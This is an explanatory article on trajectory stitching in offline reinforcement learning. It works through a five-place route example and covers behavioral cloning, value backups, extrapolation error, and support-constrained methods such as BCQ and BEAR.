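# Trajectory stitching in offline reinforcement learning

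## Learning from a fixed log of behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Usually the program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, adjusts its rule for choosing actions, and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program must learn a good rule using only a fixed log of past behavior. Older papers call the same problem batch reinforcement learning.

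A learner can get better behavior from a log of mediocre runs by combining parts of them, which researchers call trajectory stitching. If one run begins well but ends badly, another begins badly but ends well, and both pass through the same situation, the learner can combine the first run's beginning with the second's ending. This is a major reason why offline RL can outperform the people or machines whose behavior was logged. Every step of a stitched route appears in the log, but the route as a whole is new, so it isn't obvious how much safety the familiar steps provide.

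### Why learn from a log

Online training repeatedly runs a policy in the world while it still performs badly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, gives two reasons why this is often impractical. Collecting the data may be too expensive, as with robots or tutoring programs, or dangerous, as with self-driving cars, and in healthcare it is both. A hospital can't test a half-trained treatment policy on its patients, but it has years of records of what clinicians did and what happened next. Other logs come from human drivers, hand-written controllers and earlier training runs. *D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy trained offline can also serve as the starting point for later online training.

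The drawback is that mistakes stay hidden. An online learner that overrates an action will eventually try it and see the disappointing result. Liu's course notes, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an offline learner gets no such correction because it never receives new data.

### A small example and the notation

Suppose a vehicle makes two-leg trips among five places on a map, A, B, C, D and G. The log holds a hundred trips, fifty from A through B to C and fifty from D through B to G.

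| Route | Reward, first leg | Reward, second leg | Return | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| D, B, G | 0 | 6 | 6 | 50 |
| A, B, G | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| D, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody ever drove from A through B to G, but the log contains both halves of that trip and their rewards. The full trip would earn 10.

A *state* s is the situation as the learner receives it, here the vehicle's location. An *action* a is a choice available in that state, here the next place to drive to. Each action brings a numerical *reward* r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). On this map, the vehicle always reaches the chosen place. A *trajectory* τ is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run, and its *return* is the sum of those rewards. Many papers give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ,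 where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The example sets γ to 1, so returns are plain sums.

A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards, so it depends on what that policy does next. For example, the same drive from A to B has a Q-value of 10 if the policy then goes to G, and of 4 if it then goes to C.

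The *behavior policy* πᵦ is the rule, or mixture of rules, that produced the log. For example, one driver might have always gone A, B, C and another always D, B, G. At B, their combined trips look like a single rule that picks C half the time and G half the time, though neither driver behaved that way. Learning algorithms often aren't given πᵦ and have to estimate it from such frequencies.

A policy's *occupancy* d(s, a) is the share of its steps that it spends on each state-action pair, and μ(s, a) is the same share in the log. The hundred trips contain two hundred steps, fifty for each of four pairs, so μ is 1/4 for each. These four pairs make up the *support* of the log, the set of pairs with μ(s, a) above zero. A vehicle that starts at A and takes the unrecorded route to G spends half its steps on "from A to B" and half on "from B to G", so its occupancy is 1/2 for each of these pairs.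 The *density ratio* C (unrelated to place C) is the maximum of d(s, a)/μ(s, a), which is 2 here. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) takes this measure from earlier work by Rashidinejad and colleagues and applies it to the best possible policy. A value of 1 means that this policy itself produced the log, and larger values mean thinner coverage. A policy that drove straight from A to G would leave the support, and no finite C would cover it.

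*Behavioral cloning* (BC) is the simplest way to use a log. It uses supervised learning to find the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximizing the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. BC ignores rewards, whereas offline RL uses the rewards in the same log to look for the policy with the highest J(π).

### Why the state description matters

The evidence that driving from B to G yields a reward of 6 comes entirely from vehicles that started at D. Joining the two halves at B therefore assumes that a vehicle from A would get the same reward, which is true only if how it reached B makes no difference. This is an instance of the Markov assumption that the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. For it to hold, the state description must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

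Stitching can fail when what an agent can do next depends on how it got there. Suppose vehicles from D carry a permit for the road to G and vehicles from A don't. The log would contain the same trips, but the route worth 10 would not exist. Hong and colleagues built a less contrived example, a grid in which the agent's first moves determine where the goal will be. Going down triggers a switch that puts the goal in a corner with lava around it, while going right triggers one that puts it in a safe corner. An agent that knows only its current square can't tell which way to go.

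The obvious fix is to include the whole history in the state description, which satisfies the assumption but removes the shared states. "At B, having come from A" and "at B, having come from D" are now different states, and the log has no record of anyone driving to G from the first. Hong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data an offline learner needs then grows with the number of possible histories, which rises exponentially with their length. With ten possible observations per step, six steps allow a million sequences. They propose a summary that keeps only the parts of the history that affect the choice of action. For the vehicle, that would be its location and its permit, if it has one. Stitching therefore depends on a state description, usually chosen before learning starts, that includes enough history for the joins to work in practice but not so much that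 no joins are possible.

### Three ways of exceeding the log

"Doing better than the data" can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

It can mean beating the log's average return, which is 5 in the example. This doesn't require stitching. A learner could discard the fifty poorer trips, copy the rest and earn 6 every time it starts at D, though the remaining trips wouldn't help it if it started at A.

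It can also mean beating the best single trajectory, which earned 6. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) distinguishes methods on this point. Those based on cloning stay close to the best recorded trajectory, while those that compute values can "pool information across trajectories". The route A, B, G earns 10, which is more than 6, but the comparison is slightly generous because the trip worth 6 began somewhere else. The return rises from 4 to 10 for a vehicle starting at A and does not improve for one starting at D. If half the trips still start at each place, a policy that always continues to G averages 8.

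An early robotics experiment shows that a policy can take fewer steps than the average demonstration without stitching trajectories together. In *IRIS*, Mandlekar, Ramos and colleagues (2019) collected 250 demonstrations of a navigation task with one fixed start and one fixed goal. The demonstrations took 3,844 steps on average and made detours at different points, so the best route combines the first part of one, the middle of another and the end of a third. The IRIS method, which picks short recorded sequences to imitate, needed about 2,264 steps. Plain behavioral cloning needed about 2,750 by settling on one rather slow route, and batch-constrained Q-learning needed about 2,077 by crossing stretches that no demonstration had covered. These figures don't compare the policies with the *fastest* demonstration, and a low step count alone doesn't show whether a policy joined recorded fragments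 or left the recorded paths altogether. Checking that requires looking at the routes, which Mandlekar and colleagues plotted.

The remaining sense is connecting a start and an end that no trajectory contains together, such as A and G. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *GTI*, made this their explicit aim. In one set of demonstrations a robot takes bread out of a closed container and serves it; in another it picks bread up from the table and reheats it in the oven. Both pass through a moment when the bread is in a bowl, so the log implies a way from container to oven that no human demonstrated. Their method first trains a policy that makes varied choices at such crossings, then runs it to see where it ends up, and trains a second policy on the results. (Because of those extra runs, it isn't offline RL in the strict sense.)

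However, a new connection may not be a good one. The route D, B, C is as new as A, B, G but yields no reward. Any method that joins fragments at B makes both routes available, and only the rewards distinguish the better one. Conversely, every demonstration in the IRIS navigation task already runs from the start to the goal, so a policy could beat the best of them without connecting anything new.

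### Where the word came from

The idea of trajectory stitching predates the term. In *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories* (2012), Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues assembled new trajectories from a sample of recorded ones instead of fitting a general-purpose function to the data.

The term "stitching" appears in Sussex, Gottesman and colleagues' *Stitched Trajectories for Off-Policy Learning*, an undated paper whose newest reference is from 2018. The paper describes the work of Fonteneau and colleagues as closely related, and a poster by Sussex and Gottesman, *Artificial Trajectories for Off-Policy Learning*, uses both groups' terms. Stitching is now used to learn a policy, but Sussex and colleagues used it to estimate how good a given policy is, such as a new treatment policy judged from clinicians' records. The usual estimator weights each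 recorded trajectory by how much likelier the policy under evaluation was to produce it than the behavior policy. If the policy under evaluation is deterministic, a single deviating action sets the weight to zero and discards the whole trajectory. To recover some of this data, Sussex and colleagues took two discarded trajectories that both visit a chosen "stitching state", cut them there and swapped the endings, which can produce a trajectory that agrees with the policy throughout. Their method requires the future to be independent of the past only at the chosen states, which is a weaker assumption than the full Markov property.

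For a while, work on *learning* policies used other verbs: IRIS "combines" parts of solutions, Kumar's methods "pool" information, and GTI "composes" behaviors. Then Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) gave "stitching" its present sense in *D4RL*, a benchmark suite for offline RL. In their example, one recorded path leads from A to B and another from B to C, and an agent uses both to travel from A to C. They call this stitching because the agent reuses portions of existing trajectories "rather than relying on generalization outside of the dataset". They cite no predecessor for the term there, and later papers mostly credit them. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does, for example, while Hong and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Fu on deep Q-learning. D4RL probably wasn't the first to use the word, but offline RL seems to have adopted it from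 there.

The meaning of stitching has since broadened somewhat. In *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) start with a maze much like the example above, but argue that the fragments can be as short as a single decision. They imagine a log of heating and cooling control from several buildings, each run by a different policy with its own weaknesses. The trajectories have no obvious crossing point, but a learner can still pick the best recorded action in each state, whichever building it came from, and end up with a controller that none of the buildings had.

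## What behavioral cloning gets from mixed data

If the policy class is flexible enough, the policy that maximizes the behavioral cloning objective matches the recorded action frequencies, π(a|s) = n(s, a)/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s in the log and n(s, a) is the number of times action a followed. In the example, every recorded vehicle at A or D drove on to B, so the clone does the same. At B, half of the vehicles went to C and half to G, so the clone chooses each with probability 1/2. From A, it earns 4 on the first leg and an average of 3 on the second, for an average total of 7. From D, it earns 0 and then an average of 3, for an average total of 3. If half the trips start at each place, the average return is 5, the same as in the log.

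### Same average, different trips

The match is a general result. Suppose several policies βₕ produced the log, where h stands for whatever distinguished them and went unrecorded, such as who was driving. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, restate a classical theorem about such mixtures. Define a single policy

β(a|s) = Σₕ βₕ(a|s) p(h|s),

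where p(h|s) is the probability that policy h was in charge, given that the run reached s. This policy looks only at the current state, yet it has the same occupancy as the mixture. (If returns are discounted, the occupancies have to be discounted too.) Cloning the pooled log recovers β as the data grows. Expected return depends only on how often a policy collects each reward, so equal occupancy means equal return. Here that is two steps per trip, times 1/4, times the four rewards 4, 0, 0 and 6, which again gives 5.

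The theorem applies to a clone that samples its actions. A clone that always took the most frequent action would drive every time to whichever destination, G or C, had even one more trip in the data.

The clone can match the log's occupancy and still make different trips, because occupancy measures how often vehicles use each road and ignores which roads belong to the same trip. The log holds only two routes, but a hundred trips by the clone would spread about evenly over all four, with returns of 4, 6, 10 and 0. Ghugare and colleagues prove the general point with a five-state example, in which the clone travels between two states that no data-collecting policy connects, however much data those policies supply.

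Cloning does recombine fragments, but without regard to return, so it takes the worst new route as often as the best. Vehicles from A average 7 instead of 4, while vehicles from D average 3 instead of 6. A quarter of the trips earn nothing, which never happened in the log. A clone can therefore do worse than the worst run in the log, which matters to anyone who cloned the log because even that run was tolerable.

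### Cloning only the best trajectories

Behavioral cloning can use rewards in a simple way: rank the trajectories by return, discard the poor ones and clone the rest. Keeping the top half of the example's log, as before, yields a return of 6 from D but leaves no data at A. The clone would make the right turn at B, but a vehicle starting at A might never reach B. If the clone guessed uniformly among the four other places, it would reach B one time in four.

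A looser filter does better. If it keeps the top sixty trips, which means all fifty from D and any ten from A, the clone picks G at B five times in six. It then averages 9 from A and 5 from D. This works because A has only one recorded exit, so ten poor trips are enough to teach the clone the first leg. But the filter selects whole trajectories, so it can keep a good beginning only by also keeping the bad ending that follows.

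Many logs contain some complete, good trajectories, and it is hard to do better than cloning only those. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, cloned the top 10% of trajectories in nine D4RL logs of simulated walking, running and hopping robots. The average normalized score was 78.2, compared with 38.7 for cloning every trajectory, 40.8 for conservative Q-learning (CQL, a widely used offline RL method) and 75.4 for Decision Transformer, a form of conditioned imitation. On two robot-arm tasks, cloning only the successful runs succeeded 94% and 84% of the time, compared with 60% and 0% for CQL.

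These tests favor the filter. Omori and colleagues moved all of each trajectory's reward in the D4RL logs to its last step. The filter needs only the total, but a method that estimates values step by step loses most of its information about which actions helped. Omori and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found CQL ahead of Decision Transformer on the original rewards. The choice of task also matters. In their guide to choosing between the methods, Kumar and colleagues note that D4RL's locomotion logs all come from the training histories of online learners, which include good complete runs. Filtered cloning fails badly on the benchmark's harder maze tasks, where a solution has to combine several trajectories.

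### How small errors compound

With a finite log instead of the unlimited data assumed so far, the clone sometimes takes an action that the recorded policy would have avoided. That can lead it into states the log hardly covers, where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a clone makes a mistake on 1% of steps, earning one point per correct step until its first mistake and nothing from then on. On average, it loses about half a point out of 10 on a ten-step task, and about 37 points out of 100 on a hundred-step task.

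Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set out the standard form of this argument in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The clone's return falls short of the expert's by at most about R · H · L, where R is the largest possible return, H is the number of steps and L is the error rate in states that the expert visits. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows with the square of the task's length, which was for years the main theoretical objection to cloning.

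Foster and colleagues show that the objection is weaker than it seemed. The sum of log π(a|s) over a trajectory is the log-probability of the whole trajectory, apart from terms the policy can't affect. Maximizing it therefore fits entire trajectories, which an analysis that counts errors step by step doesn't capture. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall is about R log|Π|/n, where R is the maximum total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded trajectories. This has no explicit dependence on H, the number of time steps. The result requires that the candidates include the expert's policy and that all time steps share one set of parameters. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not grow with task length.

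Continuous actions, such as motor torques, can bring the problem back in a worse form. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the learner's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in H, even though the systems damp small disturbances by themselves. The proof applies to any algorithm that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, so offline RL trained only on expert data has the same problem. Possible remedies include expert data that is sufficiently spread out, policies that commit to several actions at once, and diffusion models, which can represent complicated distributions over actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on this lower bound to study the two remedies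 in its title. The lower bound describes a worst case, though. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow.

Mixed data poses a separate problem when the goal is to match the best behavior in it. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert who follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution instead. Matching the noisy behavior is easy, but matching the clean policy requires a number of trajectories that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᴴ, where H is the number of steps per trajectory, even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution. If η is 0.1, going from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the required data by about 194. However, the learner in this model sees no rewards, and with them it could potentially tell which actions were noise.

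### When offline RL should beat cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked how much those rewards are worth. For each method they derived an upper bound on its suboptimality, which is the expected gap between the best policy's return and the learned policy's return. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

- cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|Hι/N
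- offline RL: √(C*|S|Hι/N) + C*|S|Hι/N

C* is the density ratio of the best policy, |S| is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps (Foster and colleagues' n counted whole trajectories). H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, and ι is a factor that grows only logarithmically. Kumar and colleagues assume that no trajectory's return exceeds 1, for example when a robot either succeeds or fails. Their pessimistic offline RL algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the log has few examples.

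The first term of the cloning bound comes from imitating a policy that isn't the best one. It doesn't contain N, so more data never reduces it. In the example, the best policy averages 8 and the clone 5, which is a gap of 0.3 once returns are divided by 10. With C* = 2 and H taken as 2, the first term is 1, so the bound is loose, but a million more trips still wouldn't shrink the gap. Both terms of the offline RL bound shrink as N grows.

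When C* is exactly 1, cloning has the better guarantee because its bound falls with 1/N, while the offline RL bound falls only with 1/√N. A slight increase in C* can reverse this advantage. For example, if H is 100 and |S|Hι/N is 0.01, the bounds at C* = 1 are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline RL. At C* = 1.01, the cloning bound rises to 0.51, while the offline RL bound stays at about 0.11. These are upper bounds on the loss, and a method can do much better than its bound.

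**Pure expert data.** If the log comes from the best policy, neither method can beat the other in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues show that for any learner there is some problem on which it loses at least about |S|H/N, and cloning achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. All of the loss comes from states missing from the log, where neither method has data to learn from. But C* can exceed 1 even if the expert is optimal, for example when the learned policy will start from different states than the expert did.

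Offline RL can do better than behavioral cloning on near-expert data if most decisions are forgiving. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many of its actions have Q-values within a small margin of the best, and the rest are clearly worse. For example, a robot arm can approach an object in many ways, but it has to close its fingers correctly. Along a cliff edge, every state is critical. At non-critical states, the chance that offline RL picks a bad action falls exponentially with the amount of data, N, because the rewards quickly rule out such actions. For cloning, the chance falls only in proportion to 1/N. Offline RL does better if a run meets about one critical state on average. The proof is for a simplified case in which the log contains every action in every state some minimum number of times, which few expert logs would do.

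**Noisy data.** The boldest claim is that offline RL trained on noisy data can beat cloning trained on the same amount of expert data, provided the task is long. The noisy log has to cover the best policy's route well: wherever that policy spends at least b/H of its steps, the log must spend at least b. The loss is then at most about

√(Hι/(bN)) + Hι/(bN) + √(bι) + C*|S|ι/N.

Kumar and colleagues set b to √H/N and conclude that the loss grows with √H, while cloning's grows with H. But with that choice, N cancels out of the second term and leaves about √H, which is larger than 1 and so larger than any possible loss. The result compares growth rates and gives no guarantee for a particular task, so the claim depends mostly on the intuition and the experiments. The intuition is reasonable. A noisy log shows what happens after a wrong turn, which an expert's log never does, so a learner with access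 to rewards can find out what to avoid, while a clone would copy the wrong turns.

### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues first compared behavioral cloning with offline RL on ten-by-ten grids with lava, where moves go astray 10% of the time. Cloning did best on pure expert data. Offline RL did better once the starting positions changed, and its lead grew as they mixed in data from a random policy.

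The next experiments used a simulated robot arm with camera input. The arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, in some versions after clearing an obstruction. Each log contained 5,000 trajectories. The expert logs contained only successful runs of a scripted controller. The noisy logs came from a randomized version of that controller, which opened the drawer only 40 to 50% of the time. The offline RL method was CQL.

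| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp object | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object out of the way first | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The last two columns are the most informative because only the data differs between them. Noise raised the success rate by 40 to 62 percentage points.

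CQL's advantage on expert data is less solid because it depends on tuning. Without tuning, CQL scored 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3% on the three tasks, no better than cloning overall. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL using only the logged data, by tracking how its Q-values changed during training. For cloning, they reported the best version found during training, which favors cloning in the comparison.

Cloning also beat CQL on several tasks. It opened a door with a simulated hand 86.3% of the time, against 79.1% for tuned CQL. In a large maze it succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did. On expert data from seven Atari games, cloning was ahead in Pong and Q*bert and behind in the other five. Varying the starting points of expert runs in a medium-sized maze helped CQL, as the theory predicts, and it succeeded 67.0% of the time against 55.2% for cloning.

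Kumar and colleagues also examined methods between the two extremes. Filtering lowers C* but leaves fewer steps to learn from, and in their analysis the loss still grows linearly with H. Another method estimates the Q-values of the behavior policy and shifts the clone once toward the actions with high values. One shift is enough in the running example, because at B the value of G is 6 and the value of C is 0. It would not be enough if the log also contained a direct trip from A worth 8. Driving from A to B is worth only 7 under the behavior policy, since half the vehicles then go to C, so a single improvement would choose the direct trip and miss the route worth 10. On noisy Atari data, this one-step method lost to CQL in five of the seven games, often by a wide margin (23 against 125 in Seaquest).

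### What later work adds

Newer experiments mostly support the theory's main pattern. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained one network to control 16 simulated robots, using either cloning or implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline RL method that learns values from recorded actions only. On expert logs, the two methods scored almost the same, at 63.3 against 63.4 for walking forward and 67.2 against 67.1 for walking backward. On logs sampled from a learner's whole training history, IQL led by 54.6 to 49.7 going forward and 51.9 to 42.9 going backward. When 70% of the steps came from early training, when performance was poor, IQL led going forward (36.6 to 30.5) but cloning led going backward (41.4 to 38.7), so a large share of bad data evidently doesn't guarantee that offline RL will do better than cloning.

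Part of the gap in older comparisons may come from weak clones. A standard clone for continuous actions outputs one average action plus some random variation, so at a fork where half the drivers steer left and half steer right, its average action is to go straight ahead. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning with a diffusion model or a similarly expressive policy performs about as well on D4RL as many popular offline RL methods. Even a perfect clone that samples its actions only matches the log's average return, so this result suggests that those methods gained little from the rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline RL study, because if an elaborate method can't beat it, the log may lack the necessary information or the value estimates may be overfitting.

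The most serious challenge to the claim about noisy data comes from robot manipulation. In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) combined expert demonstrations with a larger amount of aimless play or failed attempts, and tested the policies from a wider range of starting positions. On five simulated tasks with play data, cloning all the data succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, while cloning only the expert data succeeded up to 19% of the time. Of two offline RL methods, CQL did no better than the expert-only clone on any of the five tasks, and IDQL roughly matched the clone on most of them. IDQL did beat the expert-only clone on all three simulated tasks with failed attempts.

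Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to continuous state spaces, where two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so there is no B at which to switch from one to the other. They found that the Q-values were often accurate near the data, but that the policy was limited to too narrow a range of actions to use them. When they added actions from nearby states to that range, success on an assembly task rose from 16% to 71%. In Kumar and colleagues' drawer experiments, by contrast, the noise came from randomizing the expert's controller, so the noisy runs probably stayed close enough to the good ones for CQL to connect them.

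## How value backups join fragments

At B, a clone turns toward G only half the time. To do so every time, a learner has to work out that G is the better destination. It also has to work out that driving from A to B is therefore worth more than any recorded trip from A earned. Most offline RL methods get both facts from a single operation, the value backup.

### The backup on the example

The *Bellman optimality backup* updates the value of a recorded state-action pair by the rule

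Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

Each backup sets a pair's Q-value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and trips end at C and G. The first round of backups sets "from B to G" to 6 and "from A to B" to 4, and leaves the other two pairs at 0. In the second round, the best action at B is worth 6, so "from A to B" rises to 4 + 6 = 10 and "from D to B" rises to 6. A third round changes nothing. A policy that takes the highest-valued recorded action in each state drives from A through B to G and earns 10.

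Evaluating the behavior policy gives different numbers. That backup replaces the maximum with an average over the recorded actions:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[Σₐ′ πᵦ(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)].

B is then worth 3 and going from A to B is worth 7, so the one-step method would prefer a direct trip from A worth 8.

Each optimality backup uses one transition: a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The backups would still arrive at 10 if the hundred trips were split into two hundred shuffled steps, with no record of which vehicle made each one. The two halves of the route connect because the step from A to B ends in the state where the step from B to G begins. The same rule handles a route pieced together from ten trajectories, but value moves back only one step per round, so the reward at the end of a 500-step route needs 500 rounds to reach the start.

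### When trajectories never quite meet

For states such as camera images or joint angles, where exact crossings are rare, learners replace the table of Q-values with a neural network Q_θ and train it to minimize

L(θ) = E[(r + γ maxₐ′ Q_θ̂(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s, a))²]

over the recorded transitions. Here θ̂ is a slowly updated copy of the network's parameters θ, which keeps the training target from moving at every step.

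Suppose vehicles from A arrive at one side of the junction, B₁, and vehicles from D pass through the other side, B₂, a few meters away. A tabular method treats these as unrelated states, so the value of "from A to B₁" stays at 4. A network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. Once it has learned that turning toward G at B₂ is worth 6, it will probably estimate close to 6 for the same turn at B₁, even though no vehicle ever made that turn there. This estimate becomes the maximum at B₁, and the value at A rises toward 10.

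Outside small tabular problems, stitching often depends on value estimates for state-action pairs that the log doesn't contain. The estimate at B₁ is right only if the two sides of the junction are alike. If a barrier separates them, the network may give the same estimate even though the route doesn't exist.

### How one bad estimate spreads

Now suppose a third road leaves B and ends in a river. Its true value is −20, but no recorded vehicle took it, and the network's estimate of its value happens to be +8. The maximum at B rises from 6 to 8. The next round of backups raises "from A to B" to 12 and "from D to B" to 8, and the resulting policy sends every vehicle into the river. Vehicles from A get −16 and vehicles from D get −20, while the worst trip in the log returned 4.

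The training loss does not reveal this, because every recorded pair satisfies the backup equation exactly and the loss is therefore zero. No recorded transition is inconsistent with the +8.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Missing data is the most obvious cause, but they list two others. In a random environment, a few recorded outcomes may not reflect the true probabilities. Training also weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the log, so the network may fit poorly on the pairs the new policy will visit.

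Estimates for unrecorded actions can do damage even if they aren't too high on average, because the backup uses the highest estimate, and only overestimates can push that too high. If the network had valued the river road at −50, nothing would have changed. If B had twenty unrecorded roads, each with an independent 5% chance of an estimate above 6, at least one estimate would exceed 6 about 64% of the time. A robot arm with continuous motor commands has an effectively unlimited number of unrecorded actions.

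The effect is large in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a standard online algorithm, on logs from a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, an online and an offline DDPG learner trained at the same time on the same data, all collected by the online learner, and the offline learner did much worse in every trial. In another, the offline learner trained on a million steps from an expert. It soon chose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. The problem also occurs when there are few actions to choose from. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on Atari games, where the player has at most a handful of joystick moves, existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the log.

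More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, gave a simulated running robot increasing amounts of expert data. Its returns stayed negative while its Q-values grew enormous. They explain this with an inequality for the error ζₖ after k rounds of backups:

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)].

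The first term, δₖ, is the new error from fitting this round's target, and the second is the worst error carried over from the next state. Training reduces δₖ only for recorded pairs, so a thousand more trips through B to C and G would not change the estimate for the river road. Consistent with this, the unmodified algorithm often did well on logs of random behavior, where every action appears, and failed on expert logs.

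### Restricting the candidate actions

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum over recorded actions only:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ with (s′, a′) in the log of Q(s′, a′)].

This excludes the river road, and the values return to 6 at B and 10 at A. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. That policy does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the log. The proof requires that the log not break off mid-route, which holds if the data consists of complete trajectories. In a random environment, the recorded frequencies of outcomes would also have to match the true ones, because the maximum can still select an action that turned out well once by chance.

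When values are stored in a table, this maximum does not depend on how often an action appears in the log. If only one vehicle in a hundred had turned from B to G and the rest had gone to C, B would still be worth 6. Such a log is a useful test of the remedies, because stitching often depends on a fragment that few trajectories contain.

With continuous actions, "recorded" needs a looser meaning, since a motor command never repeats exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model G_ω to produce actions like the recorded ones. It draws n candidates, lets a second network ξ adjust each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest Q-value:

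π(s) = argmax over i of Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), with a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G_ω(s).

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and computes its targets mostly from the lower of their estimates, which lowers values where the two disagree. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy reduces to behavioral cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning and becomes prone to the same errors.

Stitching is harder with the rare-turn log because ten candidates drawn from an accurate model of it would include the turn to G only about 10% of the time, compared with 99.9% when half the vehicles make that turn. Drawing more candidates helps, but it also makes the model more likely to produce an action that no vehicle took. In the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy on every task, including one where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time. But Kumar and colleagues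 found that, on a million steps from a half-trained policy, BCQ performed so much like a behavioral clone that it seemed mainly to imitate.

### Matching the support instead of the density

Many methods keep the learned policy π close to the behavior policy πᵦ by limiting a measure of distance between them. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/πᵦ(a|s)), which grows when π favors actions that are rare under πᵦ. If π always turns toward G at B, the divergence there is log 2 (about 0.7) when half the recorded vehicles did so, and log 100 (about 4.6) when one in a hundred did. With a limit of 1, π may always turn toward G in the first case but only about 36% of the time in the second, however good G is.

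That limit confuses how often people did something with how well the log can predict what follows. Kumar and colleagues argue that only the second should matter, and restrict the learner to policies that avoid improbable actions:

Π_ε = {π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever πᵦ(a|s) < ε}.

Within this set the policy may choose any probabilities. If ε is below 0.01, it can turn toward G every time in either log. The two kinds of constraint differ most when the log comes from near-random behavior, because a closeness constraint then forces the learned policy to be near-random too, even if the log shows clearly which actions work. Both kinds are meant to keep value estimates accurate during training, and neither limits harm by itself.

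Their analysis describes the choice of ε as a trade-off. The final loss is bounded by

γ/(1 − γ)² · [C(Π) · δ̄ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · α(Π)],

where δ̄ is the fitting error averaged over the log. C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the states the log covers, much as the density ratio does for one policy, and α(Π) measures what the learner gives up if the best policy isn't allowed. Lowering ε admits more fragments, which raises C(Π) and reduces α(Π).

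The practical method, BEAR, has to enforce this without knowing πᵦ. It compares a few actions x₁, …, xₙ sampled from the log with actions y₁, …, yₘ sampled from the policy, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′).

The kernel k is large when two actions are similar. The policy maximizes its Q-value while keeping the average discrepancy below 0.05. With many samples, MMD would also measure density. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with few samples it behaves more like a comparison with the support. In training, four or five samples worked slightly better than ten. The approximation is rough and probably fails first for actions as rare as the turn in the rare-turn log, which four samples will nearly always miss. Replacing MMD with the Kullback–Leibler divergence made results worse on data from half-trained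 policies, as expected from the argument.

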